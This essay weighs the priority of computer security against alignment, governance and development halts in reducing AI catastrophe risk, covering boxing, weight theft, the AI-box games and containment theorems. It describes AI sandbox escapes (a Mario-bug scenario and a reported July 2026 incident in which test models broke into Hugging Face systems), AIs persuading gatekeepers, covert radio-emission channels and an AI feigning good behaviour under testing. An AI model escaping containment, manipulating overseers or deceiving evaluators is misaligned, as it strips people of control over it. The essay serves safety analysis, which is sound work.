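# How much priority computer security deserves in reducing the risk of AI catastrophe

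## What security work is, and what it means to rank it

Computer security is the work of stopping people and AIs from reading, changing or using computers, data and networks without authorisation. The discipline is decades older than the worry that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, such as the deaths of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control over events. The two subjects now overlap because attackers can break into the machines that AIs run on, and the most capable AIs can break into machines themselves.

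People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have limited money and few trained staff, and they disagree about how much of either should go to security. The competing uses include alignment research (getting AIs to pursue the goals that people intend), evaluations (testing what an AI can and will do), governance (laws, standards and agreements between states) and campaigns to halt development. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "security" covers jobs so different that someone can reasonably think one urgent and another hopeless. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines AI security broadly enough to include protecting trained models, using AI in defensive tools, and containing AI agents, which are AIs that carry out long tasks on their own.

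### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeoff

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which would include hacking and persuasion. The term describes ability and implies nothing about goals. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be especially clever or malicious. The worst case for security is a misaligned superintelligence whose goals conflict with the interests of the people trying to contain it.

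Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts ten years, engineers can study each escape and rebuild the barrier for the next, slightly stronger system. If it lasts a week, a barrier designed for a system of human ability may have to contain a far stronger one before anyone has revised it. People who agree on every technical fact about today's barriers can therefore still disagree about how useful they are if they expect different takeoff speeds.

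### Four kinds of work

Boxing means running an AI in an isolated system with few, controlled channels to the outside. The adversary is the AI itself. Much of the work is building a good sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything else.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an escape that begins with a harmless task. Developers set an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human ability in all areas) to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game's bugs as thoroughly as the running and jumping, because it treats them all as features of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, which lets them raise the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its score field can hold. If the surrounding software converts that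 score to a wider number format before passing it on, a still higher score is possible, so the AGI has a reason to look for flaws in the software running the game. It finds one and can now run code on an ordinary server, where it may discover the internet and many other computers. Unless sound containment stops it at the server, an AI with goals beyond a high score could then copy itself to machines that its developers cannot switch off.

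Something similar has since happened. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that during tests of their hacking ability in July 2026, its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, the models got out through a flaw in another vendor's software and were looking for secret information that would help them in the test. The harm fell far short of catastrophe, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. Still, much as in the Mario story, models given a narrow task escaped through a flaw in the sandbox and got into another company's systems.

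Cutting every network cable (an "air gap") is not enough to contain an AI. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an air gap does not stop the AI from tampering with test records or the hardware itself, that developers sometimes create unintended connections while working around a technical problem, and that a program can send signals through a computer's radio emissions by adjusting its own calculations. They proposed defence in depth, several safeguards arranged so that an attacker must defeat all of them, together with detectors that let the developers shut the AI down partway through an escape. They also recognised that stricter containment makes an AI less useful. Restricting it to answering a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would leave it with little value. Their purpose was to make testing safe, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence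 Containment* (2017) explicitly describes containment as a tool for developing AIs with more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution.

When security work means protecting a developer's own systems from intruders, the adversary is a human thief, who may work for a criminal gang, a rival company or a state. The thief mainly wants the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies it can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, grades defences against such thieves on a scale from SL1 to SL5. There are many possible ways in. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, notes that the paper on the language model GPT-3 had 31 authors, and that each developer on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the models. It also adopts a definition of information security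 from NIST, the American standards agency, that covers disruption and destruction as well as disclosure, so the work includes guarding a training run against sabotage.

The theft of a model's weights could plausibly lead to catastrophe in a few steps. A state's hackers could trick an engineer into giving up a password, copy the weights and strip out the safety training. The state could then use the model to help build a biological weapon, or develop it further with less caution than the original developer showed. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2025), a talk by Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, Lahav observed that removing many safeguards is fairly straightforward for anyone with access to the system. A thief could therefore undo even a complete solution to alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that stolen weights could circulate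 without any of the usual safeguards, but it records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Many of the same security measures protect against both thieves and a confined AI. But a thief usually starts outside with no access, while an AI agent starts inside, often with wide permissions. Gekker and colleagues add that an AI can coordinate with copies of itself and run thousands of probes in parallel, but that without human help it cannot follow an employee through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. Spending on guards and door locks therefore protects more against thieves than against the AI.

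Hardening means making systems outside the AI, such as power grids, laboratories and common software, harder to break into. The typical adversary is a person misusing an AI, though an escaped AI would face the same defences. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes how large-scale, automated cyberattacks could take down national infrastructure, the resulting turmoil could draw great powers into conflict, and their governments could then seek devastating new weapons, including weaponised AI. A grid that withstands the attack stops this sequence at the first step. But every step is uncertain, so hardening prevents a catastrophe only in the share of cases where the attack would have led to all the later steps.

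In the remaining kind of work, AI for cyberdefence, researchers train AI to patch insecure code and detect attacks, the two tasks that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists for the area. The adversary is usually a hacker. Suppose hackers find a flaw in the ordinary software around an AI that a government uses for its own cyber operations, seize control of the AI, and use it to attack the hospitals and water supplies of a whole country. A defensive AI would prevent this if it found the flaw first or detected the intrusion within seconds.

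Hugging Face said that it detected and analyzed the July 2026 break-in largely with AI of its own. But safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that Hugging Face first tried proprietary AI models for the forensic work, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests, so it turned to a Chinese model.

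### What a priority is

A person with a budget needs to know how much risk the next unit of money or labour will remove. The importance of the whole problem is only one ingredient of the answer. Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for such comparisons around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. As EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets it out, the value of extra effort is the product of three factors, here with "risk removed" in place of the more general "good done":

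- Importance = risk removed ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying these factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the risk removed per extra dollar. Neglectedness is included because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as resources grow. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one is roughly ten times harder.

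An example with made-up figures shows how far the product can differ from importance alone. A funder has 10 million dollars and two candidate projects. "Points" are percentage points of the chance of catastrophe.

| | Hardening power grids | Better boxes for testing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if solved completely | 5 points | 1 point |
| Share of the problem that doubled spending would solve | 10% | 10% |
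| Present yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase that the next $10 million buys | 1% | 100% |
| Risk that the next $10 million removes | 0.005 points | 0.1 points |

For the grids, 10 million dollars is a hundredth of a doubling, so it solves a hundredth of 10%, or 0.1%, of a 5-point problem. For the boxes it is a full doubling and solves 10% of a 1-point problem. Hardening is five times as important and the money does twenty times less there. (The table treats returns as proportional. If every doubling solves the same share of the problem, the grid figure rises to about 0.007 points and the order stays the same.)

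Tractability can overturn this result, and much of the disagreement over boxing is about how tractable it is. If doubling the spending on boxes solved only half of one per cent of the problem, the two projects would tie. If no box could hold the AIs that matter, the product for boxing would be zero, however few people were working on it.

Real rankings show the same gap between importance and the value of extra effort. Gekker and colleagues asked 14 workshop participants to score security projects for importance and seven other experts to score the effort each would take. They divided each project's average importance by its average effort multiplied by one more than the number of existing efforts. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI had the highest importance score, 46.89, but a cost-effectiveness of only 0.18. An open library of security guidance scored 8.75 for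 importance and 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, nearly thirteen times the strategy's figure. The exact ratio deserves little trust because the panels were small, the top importance rating counted ten times as much as the next one down, and, as the paper discloses, three of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers.

The method has weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to rank above broad ones, so a motivated person can move a problem up or down by redefining it. "Computer security" is very broad, and a low score for the whole could hide a high score for one of its parts. Hardening is also difficult to score because power companies and banks pay for some of it for reasons unrelated to AI. The framework usually excludes such indirect effort when scoring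 neglectedness and lowers the tractability score to allow for it.

The assumption of diminishing returns may also fail. An attacker needs only one way in, so most of the benefit of closing ten holes may come from closing the last one. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant for constant or increasing returns, which replaces neglectedness with a measure of how existing work changes the value of additional work. The choice of variant matters for security because, where returns increase, the next dollar can do more good in a crowded field than in a neglected one.

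People hold four positions on what an extra dollar spent on security would achieve. Some think no box or hardened system can contain a superintelligence, so barriers against one are close to a waste of money. Others answer that a barrier that eventually fails can still delay a superintelligence and reveal its failed attempts. A third group puts protecting AI developers first, because human thieves are reason enough to do so whether or not anything could contain a superintelligence. A fourth group agrees that security has value but expects extra effort to remove more risk if it goes to alignment, evaluations, governance or halting development.

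## The view that no box or hardened system can hold a superintelligence

Long before capable language models existed, people were arguing that nothing could hold a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the case most persistently. The case rests on a role-playing game, an argument about usefulness and, more recently, a theorem about computation.

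### The AI-box experiment

In the early 2000s, people who discussed superintelligence often proposed keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, until the programmers were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade them to release it. Some people who favored this plan could not imagine any words that would change their minds, so he offered to play the AI himself and pay ten dollars to anyone who kept him in for the whole conversation.

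Under the rules Yudkowsky published in 2002, an AI player and a gatekeeper talk by private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words or by giving the gatekeeper a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including refusing to listen to reason or dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI player decides how any test inside the story turns out, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one that works. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

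Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. He wrote down the rules only afterwards. The players had agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he kept to the AI player's restrictions both times. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reported three more games, played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

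He therefore won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games, or three out of five overall. The higher stakes may have made the gatekeepers harder to persuade, but the gatekeepers were also different people. Yudkowsky thought the first two sincerely believed that no AI could persuade them, whereas the later ones were merely curious. Three high-stakes games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

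Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read one and say they would have acted differently. As a result, nobody else can check what happened. Ron Garret, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thought the most likely explanation was a secret $500 bribe and called secret experimental protocols "anathema to science". Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone and says he used no special trick. He also calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

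Other people have played since, with mixed results. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki article by Bloom and Multicore, reports that Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and that he too won many but not all. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, described playing one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, then rewriting the rules because he found them lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss by the gatekeeper. However, a commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* considered the original game trivially easy for any gatekeeper who actually wanted to win.

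The games show that some people who felt sure no words could move them were wrong, and that a human typing for a couple of hours was enough to move them. They don't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky won three of five games, which would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if his opponents had been a random sample. They were volunteers with an interest in the question.

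A superintelligence would be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a real developer could use safeguards that the game forbids. It could require several people to agree to a release, test the AI's claims independently and end the conversation at any moment. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but left the experiment to others. The games are a good reason not to let one person decide whether to release an AI, but they are of little use for estimating how well a carefully designed system would work.

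### The dilemma of usefulness

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now put more weight on an argument that applies even if the gatekeeper never gives in. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that it is easy to isolate an AI by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But they argue that nobody would build such an AI, because it could not cure a disease or invent anything.

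Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who will use its advice to build a new technology. Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand, since she would not need the AI if she understood them all. The AI can then act in the world through her, without persuading her to open the box. She could inspect each design before building it, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to checking a machine made by an advanced alien race with a strong motive to deceive her.

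The argument is strong against any plan to box a misaligned superintelligence and have it invent things. It is weaker where an answer is much easier to check than to find. A superintelligence might produce a ten-thousand-line proof of a mathematical theorem, and a short, well-understood program could confirm every line without anyone trusting the AI. A new vaccine can't be checked this way, because no short test rules out a harmful effect that appears five years later. How useful a boxed AI could be depends on how much valuable work can be checked as easily as the proof, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate.

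They also argue that developers will not build the box in the first place. Companies already train AIs on computers connected to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because an AI with more access makes more money. A company that restricted its AI's access would lose to a more reckless competitor. If they are right, boxing fails for commercial reasons that a law could change, though it could not make an alien machine easier to inspect.

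Testing is a partial exception to the dilemma, because an AI being tested does not have to be useful yet. Babcock and colleagues intended their containment system for this purpose. But test results influence people too. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well throughout the test, and the developers would then release it themselves.

### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) supposes that a perfect box exists and that experts are studying the superintelligence inside it. The paper argues that no procedure could let them always decide correctly whether allowing it to act would harm people. The proof uses a 1936 result by Alan Turing.

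The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the decider on its own code, then runs forever if the decider predicts that it will stop and stops if the decider predicts that it won't. The decider would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist.

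The proof turns a perfect harm checker into the decider that Turing ruled out:

1. Suppose that someone has written Harm, a program that always finishes and correctly reports whether any program R, run on any input D, would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, runs a routine that harms people.
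3. T alone hurts nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with T and I as its input. "Yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so nobody can write Harm.

For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. HaltHarm is dangerous if the conjecture is false and harmless if it is true, so a checker could not classify it without settling the conjecture.

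To apply the theorem to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available. Under these assumptions, controlling it would require the checker that the theorem rules out.

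The proof is sound, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. Roman Yampolskiy, a leading pessimist about controlling AI, observes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". A checker that cannot be right about every program may still be right about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that engineers use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as it should) in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. But they doubt that it could work for a superintelligence that has powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input.

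They may well be right about verifying the AI, but engineers could verify the box instead. A small program controlling the only exit might let through only one yes-or-no answer a day, whatever the AI computes, and engineers would not have to predict the AI to prove that the program works. The proof would cover only the exits its designers had modelled, so a signal sent through radio emissions, of the kind Babcock and colleagues described, could still get out.

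One of the paper's examples has since come to favour verification. To show how hard prediction is, Alfonseca and colleagues cite "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best one known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others had resisted every attempt to prove that they never stop. No method can determine which programs stop for every number of states, but in 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all of the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof.

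The definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the checker must let every harmless program run as well as stop every harmful one. A checker could instead approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would reject the Goldbach program at once, without knowing whether the conjecture is true. But it would also reject many harmless programs, and for a superintelligence it might reject everything worth running, which would bring back the dilemma of usefulness.

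The theorem also sets no minimum on a checker's error rate and no maximum on how long a barrier can last. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, at best, people would have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 version claims this only of "total containment", which is compatible with a box that holds for five years and then fails.

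The theorem also doesn't justify moving money from security to alignment, because if undecidability made boxing hopeless, it would make proving that an AI is aligned hopeless too. Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no procedure can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether their behavior has a given non-trivial property. "Never harms people" is such a property, whether a box or good goals are meant to ensure it.

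### From "cannot hold" to "low priority"

Someone could accept that no barrier will hold a superintelligence and still want to spend heavily on security. To conclude that security deserves a low priority, they need an argument with roughly these premises:

1. Most of the risk of AI catastrophe comes from a misaligned superintelligence.
2. No box or hardened system can hold a superintelligence.
3. Work that cannot hold a superintelligence does not lower the risk from one.

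In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that most of the risk comes from superintelligence. They expect that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that AIs able to disempower it permanently would leave it no chance to recover. This reasoning is plausible if extinction matters far more than anything short of it.

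The expert opinion cited for this view supports it less well. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Neither figure separates the risk of a misaligned superintelligence from the risk of people misusing an obedient one, possibly after stealing it.

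The games and the usefulness dilemma make it likely that no barrier can hold an AI that people want to use and that is vastly more capable than they are. The theorem adds little support. Yampolskiy writes that the general consensus among researchers seems to be that confinement cannot last, but his evidence is quotations, not a survey. One is the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". Chalmers was referring to a box that lets out no information at all.

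Scher and colleagues concede that defenders may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but they expect AIs capable of attacking those systems to arrive first. They also expect a superintelligence to invent weapons that nobody has prepared for, perhaps using nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. No one can yet test these forecasts. Researchers at RAND have replied that physical and mathematical limits apply to a superintelligence too.

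The draft treaty in the full version of the *International Agreement* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Under that definition, the claim that no defence can stop a superintelligence is almost automatically true. But whether an AI could destroy humanity depends partly on how well humanity has defended itself. If laboratories and power grids become harder to attack, an AI must be more capable to count as a superintelligence, and hardening has reduced the danger from every system that falls short of that threshold.

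The weakest premise is that security work doesn't help if it cannot hold a superintelligence. This treats the value of a barrier as all or nothing, but a lock that a burglar can pick in ten minutes is worth having if the police arrive in five. The premise would be close to true if takeoff lasted only days, because nobody could use the extra hours a barrier provided. In a slower takeoff, developers could learn from the AIs that a box could still hold, or block some of those AIs' actions, and either could affect how dangerous later AIs were.

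Even together, the premises do not show that security deserves low priority, because they do not compare it with other work. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence accounts for 90% of the risk and security does nothing about it, while a million dollars spent on security removes a fiftieth of the remaining 10%, or 0.2% of the total. If a million dollars spent on alignment removes 0.1% of the total, security is still the better use of money. The argument therefore also has to establish that something else reduces more risk per dollar, and most people who make the argument think that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence either.

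### Did the games turn researchers away from containment?

Participants in online discussions of AI safety sometimes claim that the community largely stopped talking about boxes after Yudkowsky's wins, and that nobody pressed AI developers to isolate their systems when those developers began connecting them to the internet in the early 2020s. If the claim is true, the argument above did practical damage even though its last premise is weak.

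Bloom and Multicore's article treats it as settled opinion that a box is unlikely to hold an AGI in the long term, and says the AGI would likely get out by persuading a human. The 2002 AI-box games had become a standard reference, even though their inventor called them anecdotal. Alfonseca and colleagues cite them in an academic journal as showing that even an AI restricted to answering questions could manipulate people.

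But research on containment grew, and most of the well-known technical proposals came after the games. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box* in 2012, the same year as Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity*. Bloom and Multicore collect strategies from such work, including resetting the AI's memory periodically and placing it in a virtual world where its hostile intentions would show first. A paper by Babcock and colleagues followed in 2016, and the *Guidelines* in 2017. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a later forum post, proposes that developers train an AGI inside a box made of several failsafes. Bloom and Multicore themselves say that boxing may add some safety.

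Commercial incentives are another possible explanation, besides the games, for why developers did not box their AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would have as much reason as anyone to credit the old arguments with influence, say that companies connect their AIs to everything because it is profitable. Developers with that incentive might have ignored a campaign for boxing even if there had been one. The games probably helped discredit boxing as a permanent answer to superintelligence, but there is little sign that they stopped people from studying it as a temporary one. There is no way to know what developers would have done without the games.

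### What holders of this view recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment, unlike a box, could work in principle. They do not expect anyone to achieve it soon, so they want development to stop first. MIRI, which began as a centre for technical research on alignment, has changed its work accordingly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) records that MIRI shifted its focus towards policy and public communication from mid-2023.

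Its proposed agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limits concern the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
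| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

The upper limit is just below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit on clusters is meant to make secret training too slow. At 2025 prices, it applies to anyone with more than about $500,000 of chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

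Better algorithms would erode that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take a ninth as much after two years, and the same sixteen chips could train it in under three months. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that makes frontier AI more capable. Coalition members would look for violations through inspections, intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means.

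The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible tests include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls against misuse. Scher and colleagues consider the technical problem hopeless, but they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that new methods needing less computation could defeat it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

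It would also depend on computer security. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists protecting both model weights and algorithmic secrets as measures to limit the spread of dangerous AI, because it is very hard to stop people using either once they are public. The algorithms matter because, by the calculation above, a stolen method that cut the cost of training ninefold would have the same effect on the limits as two years of open research. The list also includes restricting access to a few users and designing models to run only on specific hardware, so that stolen weights would be hard to use.

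Someone can consistently want these measures and believe that nothing can hold a superintelligence. During a halt, the adversaries would be people and governments, because the halt is meant to ensure that no superintelligence exists. So the case against boxing is not a case against security in general. Anyone who hopes for a treaty has a reason to protect weights and algorithms now, since a treaty signed after they leaked could control much less.

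Verifying the halt would also take security work, because coalition members would have to know what each other's chips were doing without exposing everything else on them. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, which would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Gekker and colleagues suggest hardware that secures model weights could let states make commitments about deployment that others can check. Scher and colleagues think methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage and could probably be circumvented, so the halt would have to begin with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the machines.

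## The view that security delays and exposes even a superintelligence

Many people who doubt that any barrier would hold a superintelligence forever still want to build barriers, because even a temporary one gives researchers time to work on alignment, and an AI that tries to break out may get caught. Some even argue that a few barriers would hold however clever the attacker became, because there are things intelligence can't do.

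### Locks that cleverness cannot open

*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Wei Dai, 2012) quotes the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who thought the only useful questions about AGI were about computer security. He argued that if programmers could make computers as secure against malicious software as a good cipher is against eavesdroppers, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has".

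His comparison was with symmetric ciphers, which use the same secret key to lock and unlock a message. They depend on one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to undo. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to guess the key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A quantum computer could cut the search to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take ten trillion years at the same speed. A superintelligence might build much faster machines, but a machine a million times faster would still need about 10⁵³ seconds to try all 2²⁵⁶ keys.

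Greater intelligence would help an AI break encryption if there were a shortcut, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. Szabo explicitly made his claim conditional on one-way functions existing. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the functions now in use are only much harder to calculate in one direction than the other, so a breakthrough in algorithms could defeat them. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that theorems about hard problems mostly concern methods that must solve every instance of a problem, and that a particular instance may still be easy to solve. For example, in 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher that relied on the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient general solution. Adi Shamir broke the basic version in 1982 because the particular knapsacks it used had a hidden structure that made them easy to solve. The best modern ciphers have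 survived decades of attacks by humans, but that doesn't show they would survive attacks by a superintelligence.

The one-time pad avoids this worry. Alice shifts each letter of her message along the alphabet by a random amount, and Bob, who has the same list of shifts, reverses them. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six scrambled letters. One list of shifts turns them into ATTACK, another turns them into DEFEND, and both lists are equally likely. A superintelligence could try all 309 million possible lists, but it would get every possible six-letter string, with no more reason to believe any one of them than it had before. So Szabo was right about at least one cipher. If the shifts are truly random, secret and never reused, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the scrambled letters alone.

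### Ways around the lock

Dai once shared Szabo's hopes. He wrote Crypto++, a free library of cryptographic software, partly to help protect people against future hostile intelligences. By 2012 he had changed his mind for two reasons.

One was that attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Szabo had linked to a 2004 report on "virus-safe" computing for Windows XP, but eight years later malware was easily getting past the newest operating systems. Dai also noted that OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written specifically to provide security, had contained flaws that let attackers in. His point gained support in 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. An attacker who had the keys didn't need to break the ciphers, which were still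 strong.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives one reason the rest of security lags behind. A provable defence starts from a security assumption, which is a precise statement of something the attacker can't do. In cryptography this might be factoring a very large number, and in an ordinary computer system it might be tampering with a small trusted core. It is unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents, and without one nobody can prove much about a defence. According to the paper, traditional measures such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs should still stop many attacks.

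Dai was too pessimistic about small programs in calling it "quite hopeless" to make software as secure as a cipher. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification, assuming the hardware works as described. Linux, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines. A developer could realistically ask for a proof of the program that controls what an AI can send out of its box, but nobody is close to one for all the software that runs a power grid.

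His other reason for changing his mind was that even perfect defenses may not protect what their owner cares about. Suppose someone lives in an impregnable fortress, and a misaligned AI sends in a wrong but extremely convincing philosophical argument that leads him to replace his own goals with the AI's. Or suppose the AI does the same to his robot servant, which still believes that it serves him. The walls are intact in both cases, so explaining what went wrong requires referring to the goals of the owner or the servant. Dai therefore concluded that solving security completely was nearly the same problem as building a "friendly" AI, the usual term at the time for an aligned one.

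This is a good argument against doing security *instead of* alignment. It is a weaker argument against ordinary security work, which is rarely meant to be complete. A bank doesn't need a theory of human values to require two signatures on a large transfer, and the rule will stop many thefts even though a very persuasive thief could persuade both signatories to sign.

In a short reply, Szabo conceded part of the argument and now called computer security one of the two most important things to study. The other was law, which people have tested for centuries against agents with very different values. Another commenter answered that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong, and that courts depend on police and soldiers who choose to obey them. Szabo also suggested work on postconditions, the conditions that a program's result must meet. If every program checked its postconditions, other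 software could ignore any result that failed. But someone must be able to write the condition down, so postconditions, like boxing, help only with work that is easy to check.

### RAND's case for safeguards that rest on limits

In 2025, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, revived Szabo's idea in a more modest form. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they propose that engineers can build effective defences on limits that bind even a superintelligence. They look for these limits in the difficulty of certain computations, in information theory and in the effort needed to change anything in the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

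Vermeer and Heitzenrater take their method from ordinary security engineering. An engineer combines primitives, basic building blocks such as one-way functions, into protocols, which set out who sends what to whom. Practices keep the protocols usable by people. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do, so that "secure enough" has a definite meaning. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to treat a superintelligence as one more attacker to model, extraordinarily capable but bounded.

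In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI named AIvan wants to read. Each time AIvan gains a new ability, they add a defence. When it can find stored keys, they move their keys offline. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that stops radio signals from leaking out. They adopt post-quantum algorithms, ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. By the end AIvan can invent new physics, and they fall back on a one-time pad made from true randomness. Alice and Bob remain vulnerable, but each layer forces AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy and makes it more likely that somebody notices, which gives the defenders a chance to respond.

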